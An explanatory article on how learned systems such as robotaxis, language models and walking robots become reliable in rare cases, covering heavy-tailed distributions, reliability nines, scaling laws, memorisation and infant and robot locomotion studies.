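# Reliability of learned systems in rare cases: how it is achieved and how it is measured

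## Rare cases, failure rates and reliability thresholds

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data or from practice, not from hand-written rules. Language models, driverless cars and many walking robots are learned systems. They master common situations early and rare ones late, much as infants do when learning to walk and talk. For many uses, mastering the rare situations matters most, because people will accept or pay for a system only once the combined rate of all its rare failures falls below some low threshold. Research on reliability in rare cases covers how to lower that rate and how to measure it.

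Suppose a driverless taxi can handle 99 trips in 100 on its own, but on the other one a human has to step in to prevent an accident. Nobody knows beforehand which trip that will be, so the operator still has to pay a driver to sit in the car for all 100. Partial automation, such as cruise control and automatic emergency braking, has some value, but far less than a car that needs no driver.

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). If one ride in 100 failed, there would be about 510 failures a day. If one in 10,000 failed, there would be about five. About 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time to answer requests from 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Outsiders cannot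 work out how often the cars would have failed without this help. Seven companies, including Waymo, answered a senator's inquiry about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its assistants step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Heavy tails and Zipf's law

The situations in which a good driverless car fails have little in common. *Patronus* (2026), a paper on automated driving, gives three examples: a parked delivery truck that blocks the only open lane, someone who walks into the road far from any crossing, and a worker who waves cars through a red light. Some cases are hard only because of how ordinary things are combined. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares two scenes that each contain a stop sign, a pole and a person. In one, a pedestrian has a hand on a fixed pole, and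 the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car should wait until the worker flips the sign.

The input distribution is how often each kind of situation occurs in a stated use. Its head is the few kinds that make up most cases, and its tail is the many kinds that are each rare. The tail is heavy when the rare kinds together make up too large a share of cases to ignore. Coverage is the share of cases encountered in use that the system handles acceptably, so common kinds count for more than rare ones. The taxi above has a coverage of 99%.

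Zipf's law is the usual mathematical model of a heavy tail. Rank the kinds of situation from the commonest to the rarest, and let p_i be the share of all cases that belong to kind number i. The law holds that

p_i ∝ i^(−β),

where a smaller exponent β means a heavier tail. To turn the proportions into shares, one divides each by the sum of i^(−β) over all kinds. The law takes its name from the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who observed it in word counts in the 1930s, although Estoup had published the finding in 1916, as *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) recounts. For words β is close to 1, so that the tenth most common word turns up about a tenth as often as the most common.

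Small changes in β have large effects. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, use β = 2 for a moderate tail and β = 1.25 for a heavier one. With an unlimited number of kinds, those two values give the following shares:

| | β = 2 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the single commonest kind | 61% | 22% |
| Share of the 100 commonest kinds | 99.4% | 72.5% |
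| Share of all the other kinds together | 0.6% | 27.5% |
| Kinds needed to cover 99% of cases | 61 | about 57 million |
| Kinds needed to cover 99.9% of cases | 608 | about 570 billion |

In the right-hand column, each kind beyond the hundredth accounts for fewer than one case in 1,400, but together those kinds make up more than a quarter of all the cases the system meets. Their combined share grows as β approaches 1. *Effective Frontiers* (2026), a mathematical treatment of learning curves, states that in this limit the combined share of infinitely many rare patterns "remains significant".

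These figures are illustrative and were not measured on any road. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, describe driving as heavy-tailed but do not estimate its exponent from traffic. The count of 57 million also assumes that a system must learn every kind separately. A system that generalises will handle many kinds it has never encountered, and learned systems differ in reliability in large part because they differ in how far they generalise.

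Several kinds of failure can also share a cause. Koopman's team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it in rain or near construction sites. Missing people in raincoats and missing people in high-visibility vests were therefore part of the same failure mode, a class of failures with a common cause that one repair could remove.

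Collecting more of the same data adds rare cases slowly. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on simulating roadworks, notes that each additional hour of fleet driving yields mostly common scenarios, so rare ones become more and more expensive to collect. Developers therefore change the mix of cases. In training, they can use a curriculum, which is a rule for choosing the situations the learner meets next, or domain randomisation, which varies a simulator's physical properties, such as friction or weight, so that reality falls within the range trained on. In testing, they can use importance sampling, which means running failure-prone inputs more often than they occur, then reweighting the results to estimate the true failure rate.

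### Nines, and what they count

Engineers often express reliability in nines. Three nines is 99.9% success, five nines is 99.999%, and each additional nine divides the failure rate by ten. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a million queries to a language model, where three nines means 1,000 failures and five nines means 10. Among models that all exceeded 99.9% on the paper's tasks, estimated failure rates still differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

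A reliability target such as "four nines" (99.99%) is meaningful only if it is clear what is being counted. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, under a stated definition of failure. Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, such as requests, hours or miles. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from Google's book on running large online services, gives the same target in two units. Four nines allows 52.56 minutes of downtime a year when measured by time, or 250 failed requests a day when measured by requests for a service that receives 2.5 million a day. Google prefers to count requests because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always up, so measuring by time would show almost no failures.

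The reliability figure for human driving depends on what counts as a failure and on the unit of measurement. The Technium's *The March of Nines* roughly estimates that drivers cause one injury per million miles and one death per 100 million. Per mile, that is six nines of reliability for injuries and eight for deaths. The same injury rate gives five nines per ten-mile trip and two nines per year for someone who drives 10,000 miles.

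### How errors add up over many steps

Each step of a long task must be far more reliable than the task as a whole. If a task has n steps, each step fails independently with probability f, and one failure ruins the task, then the task succeeds with probability (1 − f)^n. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, this rises to about 90%. A software agent that must complete 100-step tasks 99% of the time needs about 99.99% reliability per step. When failures are rare, the task's failure rate is approximately n times f.

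*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes n tasks without failure, when tasks occur as often as they would in a specified use. The definition assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently, and the paper does not cover agents whose steps depend on one another through memory or tools.

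That exception applies to much practical use, and dependence between steps can make the real success rate lower or higher than the product above. After small errors, a driving policy (the learned rule that determines what a robot or agent does from what it observes) may drift into states that its training data never covered, where its errors compound. *Patronus* describes this as a standard weakness of policies that learn by imitating human drivers. The success rate per step then falls as the task goes on, so the product is too high. The product is too low for an agent that notices and undoes its mistakes.

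Assuming that failures are independent also makes backup systems look more reliable than they are. If one copy of some data is available 99.9% of the time, three copies in separate places would in theory give 99.9999999% availability, or "nine nines". Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017), who ran such services at Google, warn in *The Calculus of Service Availability* that the real figure will be "nowhere close to nine 9s", because one network fault can make several copies unavailable at once.

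### Why thresholds differ between uses

The reliability threshold of a use is the failure rate below which that use becomes acceptable or worthwhile. It depends first on the consequences of a failure. European rules for new vertical take-off aircraft, as the International Federation of Airworthiness describes them, tolerate a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic failure only once in a billion hours in the most demanding category. The FAA's *AC 25.1309 1B*, the American counterpart for large aeroplanes, also grades failures by severity, from no safety effect to catastrophic. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), every safety-critical field ties its reliability targets to the consequences of failure.

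A single product can therefore have several thresholds. Google's chapter gives the example of a contacts application, where a profile picture that sometimes fails to load is a nuisance, but showing one user's private contacts to another could justify shutting down the whole service until engineers fix the fault.

Rare cases can also restrict a product's operational domain, meaning the places and conditions in which it is permitted to run. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Most rides never encounter this kind of case. Waymo continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

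Even a low failure rate produces many failures if a system is used often enough. A car that broke down every 10,000 miles would be unlikely to fail on any one journey, but it would strand many motorists more than once a year.

A product that others build on needs an even lower failure rate, because its failures can cause failures in the products that depend on it. Treynor and colleagues describe Google's "rule of the extra 9", under which any component that a service cannot run without should have one more nine of availability than the service itself. In their example, a service with four nines (99.99% availability) may be down for 53 minutes a year. Five such components with five nines each could cause 26 minutes of that downtime, leaving 27 for the service's own faults. If the components had only four nines each, they could cause five times the downtime the service is allowed in a year.

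Some uses need much less reliability. A person whose smartphone works 99% of the time cannot tell whether an online service is 99.99% or 99.999% reliable, so Google treats its reliability targets as maximums as well as minimums. After buying YouTube in 2006, Google set a lower target for it than for its business products because new features mattered more. Treynor and colleagues make an exception for antilock brakes and pacemakers.

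Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggests that a product becomes worth selling once its failure rate falls below some threshold t, which varies by field. Sales then attract investment, which lowers the failure rate further and makes the product more valuable. The threshold need not be sharp. In Shah's invented example, a failure rate of 0.1% might win 1% of the potential market, 0.01% might win half of it, and 0.001% might win 99%. Nearly all the value arrives as the failure rate falls by this last factor of 100, after a long stretch of work that earns little. On this view, the claim that the value lies in the tail mostly means that t is very low and that reaching it takes more effort than people expect. Shah offered this account in an argument over whether developers can reach such thresholds by fixing failures one at a time, and thinks that in some fields they can.

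### The march of nines

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described improving reliability as a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work." A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy recalled taking a faultless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thinking that the technology was very close. He estimated that in his roughly five years at Tesla, the team got through "maybe three nines or two nines", with more still to go.

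Taken literally, the claim means that the failure rate falls exponentially with effort, so adding four nines takes four times as much work as adding one. Other engineers expect the effort to grow with each nine. The Technium reports Karpathy's version, as workplace folklore, and a harsher one in which each nine takes ten times the effort of the one before. Google's chapter warns that an improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the previous one, though that cost is for spare servers and engineers' time, not for training a learned system.

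Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work is optimistic compared with what Zipf's law suggests. Each added nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. If effort rose in proportion to the number of kinds of situation covered, each nine would take about ten times as much work as the last at β = 2, and about 10,000 times as much at β = 1.25. For the work per nine to stay constant, an hour of late work has to cover far more kinds of situation than an hour of early work did. That could happen if the system generalises better as it improves or if engineers keep finding better methods. Karpathy offered no measurements, and did not say what counted as a failure or the unit over which failures were counted. His claim is best read as an experienced engineer's rule of thumb about why a good demonstration can precede a product by a decade.

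Karpathy expects the same gradual improvement in reliability wherever mistakes can do serious harm, including in production software, where one error can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel objected that self-driving developers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which newer models already have, so applying these models to a new field might be more like moving a working self-driving taxi to a new city. Karpathy was not sure how much of this ability newer models provide without further work, and said that language models still have many gaps to fill.

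## Why training covers common cases first

When a system trains on randomly collected examples, common situations appear early and rare ones late. A situation that makes up a share p of all cases appears about once in every 1/p examples. In the first 10,000 examples, a situation that occurs once in 100 cases will appear about 100 times, while one that occurs once in a million cases has a 99% chance of not appearing.

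### The chance of an unseen case

Suppose a system has trained on n examples, each drawn independently from its input distribution. Any one example misses kind i with probability 1 − p_i, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p_i)^n. The next case belongs to kind i with probability p_i. Multiplying the two and adding up over all kinds gives the chance that the next case is of a kind the system has never met:

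unseen share = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n.

For kinds much commoner than one in n, the factor (1 − p_i)^n is close to zero. For kinds much rarer than one in n, it is close to one. The sum is therefore roughly the combined share of all kinds rarer than one in n. Under Zipf's law, where p_i ∝ i^(−β), about n^(1/β) kinds are commoner than that, ignoring constants. When β is above 1, the combined share of all kinds beyond rank k falls as k^(−(β−1)). Putting k = n^(1/β) gives

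unseen share ∝ n^(−(β−1)/β).

At β = 2 the exponent is −1/2, so cutting the unseen share tenfold takes 100 times as much data. At β = 1.25 the exponent is −1/5, and the same cut takes 100,000 times as much. With the constants included, the formula gives these approximate figures:

| | β = 2 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen share after 10,000 examples | 0.69% | 17% |
| Unseen share after 1 million examples | 0.069% | 6.8% |
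| Examples needed for an unseen share of 1% | 4,800 | 15 billion |
| Examples needed for an unseen share of 0.1% | 480,000 | 1.5 quadrillion |

With each added nine of coverage, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, the kinds of cases still missing make up only a tenth as much of the incoming data as before. The amount of randomly collected data therefore has to grow by ten times the factor by which the number of covered kinds grows. If the number of covered kinds doubles, for example, the amount of data has to grow twentyfold.

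The failure rate can be lower than the unseen share because the system generalises to some unseen kinds, or higher because it also fails on some kinds that appeared only once or twice in training.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Nobody knows the true frequencies p_i for road traffic or for requests to a language model. The Good–Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, approximates the chance that the next example will be of a new kind without using these frequencies. It divides the number of examples that are the only one of their kind in the data by the total number of examples, n. If 300 of 10,000 recorded road scenes are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next scene will be of a new kind is about 3%.

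The estimate works because kind i appears exactly once in n examples with probability n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Summing this over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once. For any distribution, dividing that number by n gives Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1), which is the expected unseen share after n − 1 examples.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) describes a case in which the frequencies of 50,000 kinds follow Zipf's law with β = 1 and the learner receives 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 17% of new cases will therefore be of kinds the learner has not seen.

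Using the estimate requires deciding which scenes count as the same kind. Finer categories leave more scenes that are the only one of their kind, which raises the estimated share of unseen cases. The examples must also come from the same distribution as future cases, so an estimate from dry-weather driving does not apply to snow.

### The signal-to-noise argument

A system may not learn a rare case from a single example. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that common examples interfere with learning rare ones when common situations have several right answers. For example, a driver could safely merge either left or right, but a recording shows only the choice the driver made.

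The mathematical model is a small neural network with one hidden layer. Nine-tenths of its training examples are variations on a single common case, which has two equally correct labels. A coin flip decides which label is used each time. The remaining tenth are rare cases whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and each has one fixed label. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent, which shifts its weights slightly after each example to make that example's label more likely.

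Take a rare case that occurs with probability p. After T training steps it has come up about pT times. Its label is always the same, so every shift pushes the relevant weights in the same direction, and the total signal grows as pT. The common case comes up in nine steps out of ten, and its random labels push the weights back and forth. These shifts cancel on average but leave a random drift that grows as √T. Only about 1/√d of the drift falls along the one direction that matters for the rare case, where d is the number of dimensions of the input. The noise is therefore about √(T/d), and

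signal / noise ≈ pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td).

The network can learn the rare case reliably only once this ratio reaches about 1, which requires T to be at least about 1/(d·p²). A case that is half as common therefore needs four times as much training. The unseen-case formula would give only twice as much, since the case first appears after about 1/p steps.

Under Zipf's law, the error then falls as T^(−(β−1)/(2β)), with an exponent half that of the unseen share. At β = 2 the error falls as T^(−1/4), so cutting it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much training. At β = 1.25 it falls as T^(−1/10), so the same cut takes ten billion times as much.

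The argument applies less widely than a reader might infer from these figures, because 1/(d·p²) is larger than 1/p only when p is below 1/d. If d were 10,000, the noise would slow learning only for cases rarer than one in 10,000.

The noise may also fade during training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that their task is solvable by constructing a network in which the neurons for rare cases are inactive on common examples. Gradient descent does not change the incoming weights of this type of neuron when it is inactive, so once training has produced this separation, the common examples no longer disturb what the network has learned about the rare ones. The article does not show how early in training this happens.

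The model also rules out most generalisation. Its rare cases can have random labels, so learning one label doesn't help the system predict another. Real rare cases share features with common ones. For example, a pedestrian in a carnival costume still has legs and walks. *Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning* (2022) analyses a different model, in which features learned from common subcategories help the system classify rare ones.

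Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that the problem is worse in deep networks because noise compounds from layer to layer, but they offer no proof or experiment. They also have a commercial interest in the conclusion, because their company, Mobileye, sells an alternative to the purely data-driven approach they criticise. The article ends by directing readers to it.

### How fast language models learn from data

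Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla law" for language models as evidence that real systems learn this slowly. They state that error falls as T^(−α), with α below 0.1. At α = 0.1, cutting the error a hundredfold would take 10^20 times as much data.

The paper behind the Chinchilla law reports a much larger exponent. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

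L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the lowest loss any model can reach, because text itself is partly unpredictable. With a data exponent of 0.28, cutting the last term a hundredfold takes about 14 million times as much data, a factor trillions of times smaller than 10^20.

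An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), reports exponents below 0.1, about 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. It fitted the whole loss, without a separate term for the part that training can never remove. Because it includes that part, the whole loss falls more slowly than the part that training can reduce. The signal-to-noise argument concerns error that training can reduce, so 0.28 is the better comparison.

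That figure is uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempted replication, refitted the formula to 240 data points and found that the published floor and data exponent were significantly off. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula also predicts poorly for models trained with much more computing power than those used to fit it, and its predictions get worse as that gap grows. Neither exponent is therefore reliable for extrapolating over many powers of ten.

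Even an exact exponent would not explain why learning is slow, because different formulas can give the same value. An exponent of 0.28 fits the unseen-case formula if β is about 1.4 and the signal-to-noise formula if β is about 2.3. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calculates the data exponent without using rare kinds. It uses how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model uses more of the preceding text, and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. For one collection of text it predicts an exponent of about 0.185, and the results from small models trained on that text were consistent with the prediction.

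### Memorising single examples

Feldman argues that a system trained on heavy-tailed data has to memorise individual examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. He defines an example's label as memorised if the model predicts it after training on the full data, but probably would not after training on the same data without that example. Statistical theory has traditionally treated memorisation as a fault, because a model that fits every unusual example may be fitting noise.

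Suppose a collection of n photographs contains a single picture of an unusual bird. Remembering its label will help if similar birds make up about one in n future cases, but it gains nothing if the picture is an outlier of a kind that will almost never recur. A learner cannot tell which is true from one example. In a heavy-tailed distribution, kinds that each make up about one in n cases together account for a considerable share of the total, so a learner that ignores one-off examples loses accuracy. Its best option is to memorise them all, including the outliers.

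Feldman also calculates the cost of not doing so. On average, the error exceeds the best possible by at least

τ × (number of one-off training examples that the model gets wrong),

where τ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In the example with 50,000 kinds, τ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common labels to choose from, even the best learner has an error of about 15%, because it has to guess on unseen kinds. A learner that does not fit the one-off examples adds about seven percentage points to that.

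Techniques that limit memorisation should therefore reduce accuracy most on rare cases. Feldman applies this argument to model compression and to differentially private training, which protects personal data by limiting how much any one example can affect the model. In one set of results he cites, private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers.

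*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that later experiments have confirmed the theory for image classification and language tasks. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) claims to be the first to test it on language. However, the survey cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) adds that Feldman shows that memorisation is necessary, but not under what conditions a system that memorises will learn successfully.

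*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) finds that memorising a rare example can help even when nothing nearly identical happens again. In its model, each example contains a few features from a long list, most of them rare. A system that has memorised rare features from separate examples can sometimes handle a case that combines them. This matters for driving, where some hard cases are unusual combinations of familiar things.

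### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) models learning as acquiring separate skills or pieces of knowledge, such as adding numbers or a single rarely mentioned fact. In this model, each is either learned or not, and a network learns the most frequently used ones first. The model also assumes that how often skills are used follows Zipf's law.

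If a skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the time needed is proportional to 1/p, where p is the skill's frequency. With D examples, a network learns about D^(1/β) skills, and the removable part of its loss falls as D^(−(β−1)/β), with the same exponent as in the unseen-case formula. If each skill takes 50 examples instead of one, the time needed for every skill grows by the same factor and the exponent doesn't change.

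Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial task made up of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three specific digits in a string of 100 binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The most common subtasks came up far more often than the rest, with β = 1.4. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Performance on any one subtask stayed flat for a while and then improved suddenly. Because these improvements came at different times, the average loss fell smoothly, approximately along the predicted curve. A smooth average can therefore hide the fact that the system has not begun to learn some rare skills.

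Every question in this task had one right answer, so the experiment supports a learning time of 1/p when labels are unambiguous. It did not test Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument that ambiguous labels raise this time to 1/p².

Michaud and colleagues studied real language using seven language models of different sizes, the largest with 6.4 billion parameters. Prediction improved abruptly at a particular model size for some tokens, but for most it improved at several sizes, which suggests that predicting them draws on several skills. A rare situation may also depend on a mixture of common and rare skills, in which case a system would get it partly right long before handling it reliably.

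The model also predicts that if the parameter exponent is α, the data exponent should be α/(α + 1). The Chinchilla parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, a little below the measured 0.28. The parameter exponent from Kaplan and colleagues implies 0.07, below the measured 0.095. Similarly, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

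*Physics of Skill Learning* proposes an alternative "Domino" model, in which the exponents for parameters and training steps are equal. In effect, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training time, so rarer skills do not take longer and longer to learn. The paper reports that this model is closer to published results but does not present it as a full description. With β = 1, both models predict that larger networks perform no better, which is wrong.

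### The faster fall in loss during 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models, which seem to contradict predictions of slow progress (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before further training turns it into an assistant. The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

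Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and about 17% a year at the later one.

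These figures are evidence against any forecast that extended the slow trend of 2022–2025. The exponents above could still be right, because they relate loss to data or computing power, while OpenAI plotted loss against the date. A developer that scales up its training runs faster will see loss fall faster along the same curve. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis.

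OpenAI may also have been catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the accumulated research and unused computing power then took effect together. That would bend the trend sharply without any change in how models learn. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. He doubts it, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

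The larger problem for reliability is that loss is an average over tokens, not a failure rate. Michaud and colleagues found that models predicted the most common group of tokens almost perfectly, and that a minority of badly predicted tokens accounted for most of the loss. A large drop in loss therefore probably means that hard predictions have improved. But hard predictions are not necessarily rare, and a sample of one company's code contains few of the situations that matter in other uses.

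Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's falling loss curve and noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that the general capability of openly available reasoning models with the same loss still rose about half as fast as that of the best openly available reasoning models.

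Developers can also change the data, although the unseen-case formula and the signal-to-noise argument both assume a fixed distribution. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn against collecting more of the same data, but they do not dispute that such gains are possible, and they too recommend choosing data more carefully.

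## How infants and robots learn to walk on unfamiliar ground

Infants and legged robots often walk on ground they have never practised on, so they can become reliable only by generalising. Walking is also convenient for studying reliability because its main failure, a fall, is easy to recognise and count.

### How often infants fall

Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, observed infants aged 12 to 19 months during free play. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, or one fall every 139 steps. As they gained walking experience, they took more steps, travelled farther and fell less.

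Infants who start to walk give up a way of moving they have already mastered. *The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) compares experienced crawlers with new walkers, both about 12 months old. In the table below, the last two rows follow from the first three.

| | Experienced crawlers | New walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Falls per hour | 17 | 32 |
| Steps per hour | 636 | 1,456 |
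| Metres travelled per hour | 100 | 297 |
| Steps per fall | 37 | 46 |
| Metres per fall | 6 | 9 |

New walkers fall almost twice as often per hour as crawlers, but they move so much more that they fall no more often per step or per metre. The unit of exposure therefore determines whether walking looks worse than crawling.

Most of these figures come from a laboratory playroom, and infants might fall more or less often at home. *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments?* (Marencakova, Price and colleagues, 2019) reports that Adolph's group found no difference in falls per hour between 15 infants at home and 70 in the laboratory. Marencakova and colleagues also analysed 20 home videos from YouTube. The ten novices fell 15 times in 204 seconds of footage, and the ten more experienced walkers did not fall in 96 seconds. The novices fell more, as expected, but the clips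 are too short to give a reliable rate, and parents chose which ones to post.

### Why crawling experience does not protect new walkers

By 12 months, experienced crawlers can tell a safe slope from a risky one to within 2 degrees, and a safe drop-off from a risky one to within 1 cm. When a slope is too steep to crawl down headfirst, they slide down, back down or stay where they are.

New walkers of the same age lack this judgement. They walk over the edge of a 50-degree slope in 75% of trials and over a 90 cm drop-off in 50%, and an experimenter has to catch them. When experimenters placed new walkers at the top of a steep slope on their hands and knees, about half the time the infants stood up, walked over the edge and fell.

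Adolph (2000), in *Specificity of Learning*, found the same pattern at an earlier change of posture, from sitting to crawling. She tested nine-month-olds at the edge of a gap in both postures, when they had more practice at sitting. The infants avoided reaching across gaps that were too wide when they were sitting, but reached for the far side and fell in when they were crawling. They had evidently not learned a general rule that gaps are dangerous. Adolph concludes that infants judge a gap against their balance in a given posture, and have to learn this separately for each posture.

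Experience generalises much further within one posture. *Variety Wins* (Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that experienced walkers judge slopes to within 2 degrees, as crawlers do. Walkers also allow for changes to their own bodies, such as a heavy shoulder pack or slippery shoes. Practice on ordinary floors therefore helps infants handle unusual ground, but they can lose much of that ability at once when they change how they move.

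### Robots trained on infants' paths

Infants rarely walk in straight lines. They curve, double back, step sideways and stop often, even when nothing is in their way. Ossmy and colleagues used simulated robots to study whether this variety helps infants learn. Testing this on infants would be difficult because they walk far more in everyday life than a training programme could add or control.

Researchers filmed 90 infants, aged 10 to 19 months, for 20 minutes each in a 6-by-9-metre playroom and recorded the position of every step. The robots were simulated versions of the Nao, a humanoid 57 cm tall. A hand-written program controlled each robot's walk using more than 40 adjustable numbers, such as the maximum step size and the height of the torso. Training searched for better values for 25 of these numbers. It rewarded a robot for covering distance towards a series of targets, and penalised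 it for falling or for overshooting a target where it should have stopped.

For the first tournament, Ossmy and colleagues picked 15 infants at random and joined four minutes of walking from each into a one-hour training course for one group of robots. Three other groups trained on straight lines, circles or squares, and a fifth kept the program's original settings. Each team of 11 identically trained robots then played 1,000 simulated football matches against every other team. All teams used the same kicking and other skills.

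| Training paths | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' paths | 2,888 | 1,037 | 75 |
| Squares | 1,898 | 1,769 | 333 |
| Circles | 1,696 | 1,514 | 790 |
| Straight lines | 611 | 1,094 | 2,295 |
| No training | 0 | 400 | 3,600 |

The infant-trained team beat the line-trained team by an average of 2.74 goals a match, but the square-trained team by only 0.25.

The second tournament compared infants with one another. Ossmy and colleagues sorted the other 75 infants into five groups of 15 by how much their walking varied in path shape, step direction and number of steps, and by how often they stopped and started. The team trained on the group with relatively high values on all four measures won 3,420 of its 5,000 matches and lost 54. A line-trained team did not score in 5,000 matches.

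The first tournament does not isolate the effect of variety. The infant course lasted an hour, while the straight-line course was ten seven-second walks, so the infant-trained robots also had more walking to learn from in each round of training. The second tournament is better evidence, because all five infant-trained teams used courses of the same kind and length and their results still differed. But the groups differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell which kind of variety mattered. Ossmy and colleagues also list only one set of trained values per team. A thousand matches are enough to compare those teams precisely, but not to show whether retraining them would produce the same ranking.

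The results are weaker evidence about infants. The robots began with a program that already let them walk slowly without falling, while infants have to learn to coordinate their legs as their bodies grow. Football also rewards the sharp turns and sudden stops found in infants' paths but not in straight lines, so the robots trained on infants' paths may have won because their training resembled the test. The matches also don't show that infants' paths are better than other varied paths. The 2017 world champions in this league had trained on a varied course that engineers chose by hand.

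The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that practice on varied paths can prepare a robot for situations that never occurred in training. The robots had trained alone, but they played on a field full of moving opponents. However, Ossmy and colleagues counted goals rather than falls, and the robots played on flat ground.

### Randomised simulators and terrain curricula

A robot trained with a single value for ground friction may fail on a wet floor. Domain randomisation guards against this by varying such values between simulated runs.

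In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) used this approach to train a policy that let ANYmal, a four-legged robot from the Swiss company ANYbotics, walk on rough natural ground outside the laboratory. The policy used no cameras, only measurements of the robot's joint positions and body movement. Lee and colleagues found that randomising the simulator and modelling the motors accurately were not enough for rough ground, so they added a curriculum that adapted the terrain to the policy's current ability.

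A few numbers, such as the height of a step, describe each simulated terrain. Lee and colleagues define a terrain's traversability as the share of time in which the robot moves in the commanded direction faster than 0.2 metres a second, about a third of its top speed. The curriculum looks for terrains with a traversability between 0.5 and 0.9, which are neither hopeless nor easy. It repeats four steps:

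1. Simulated robots try to cross a set of terrains, and the policy learns from these attempts.
2. Each terrain k gets a weight w_k, the share of attempts on it in which traversability was between 0.5 and 0.9.
3. The program draws the next set of terrains from the current one, choosing terrain k with probability w_k / Σw.
4. Each number that describes a chosen terrain has a fixed chance of moving to a neighbouring value, such as a slightly higher step.

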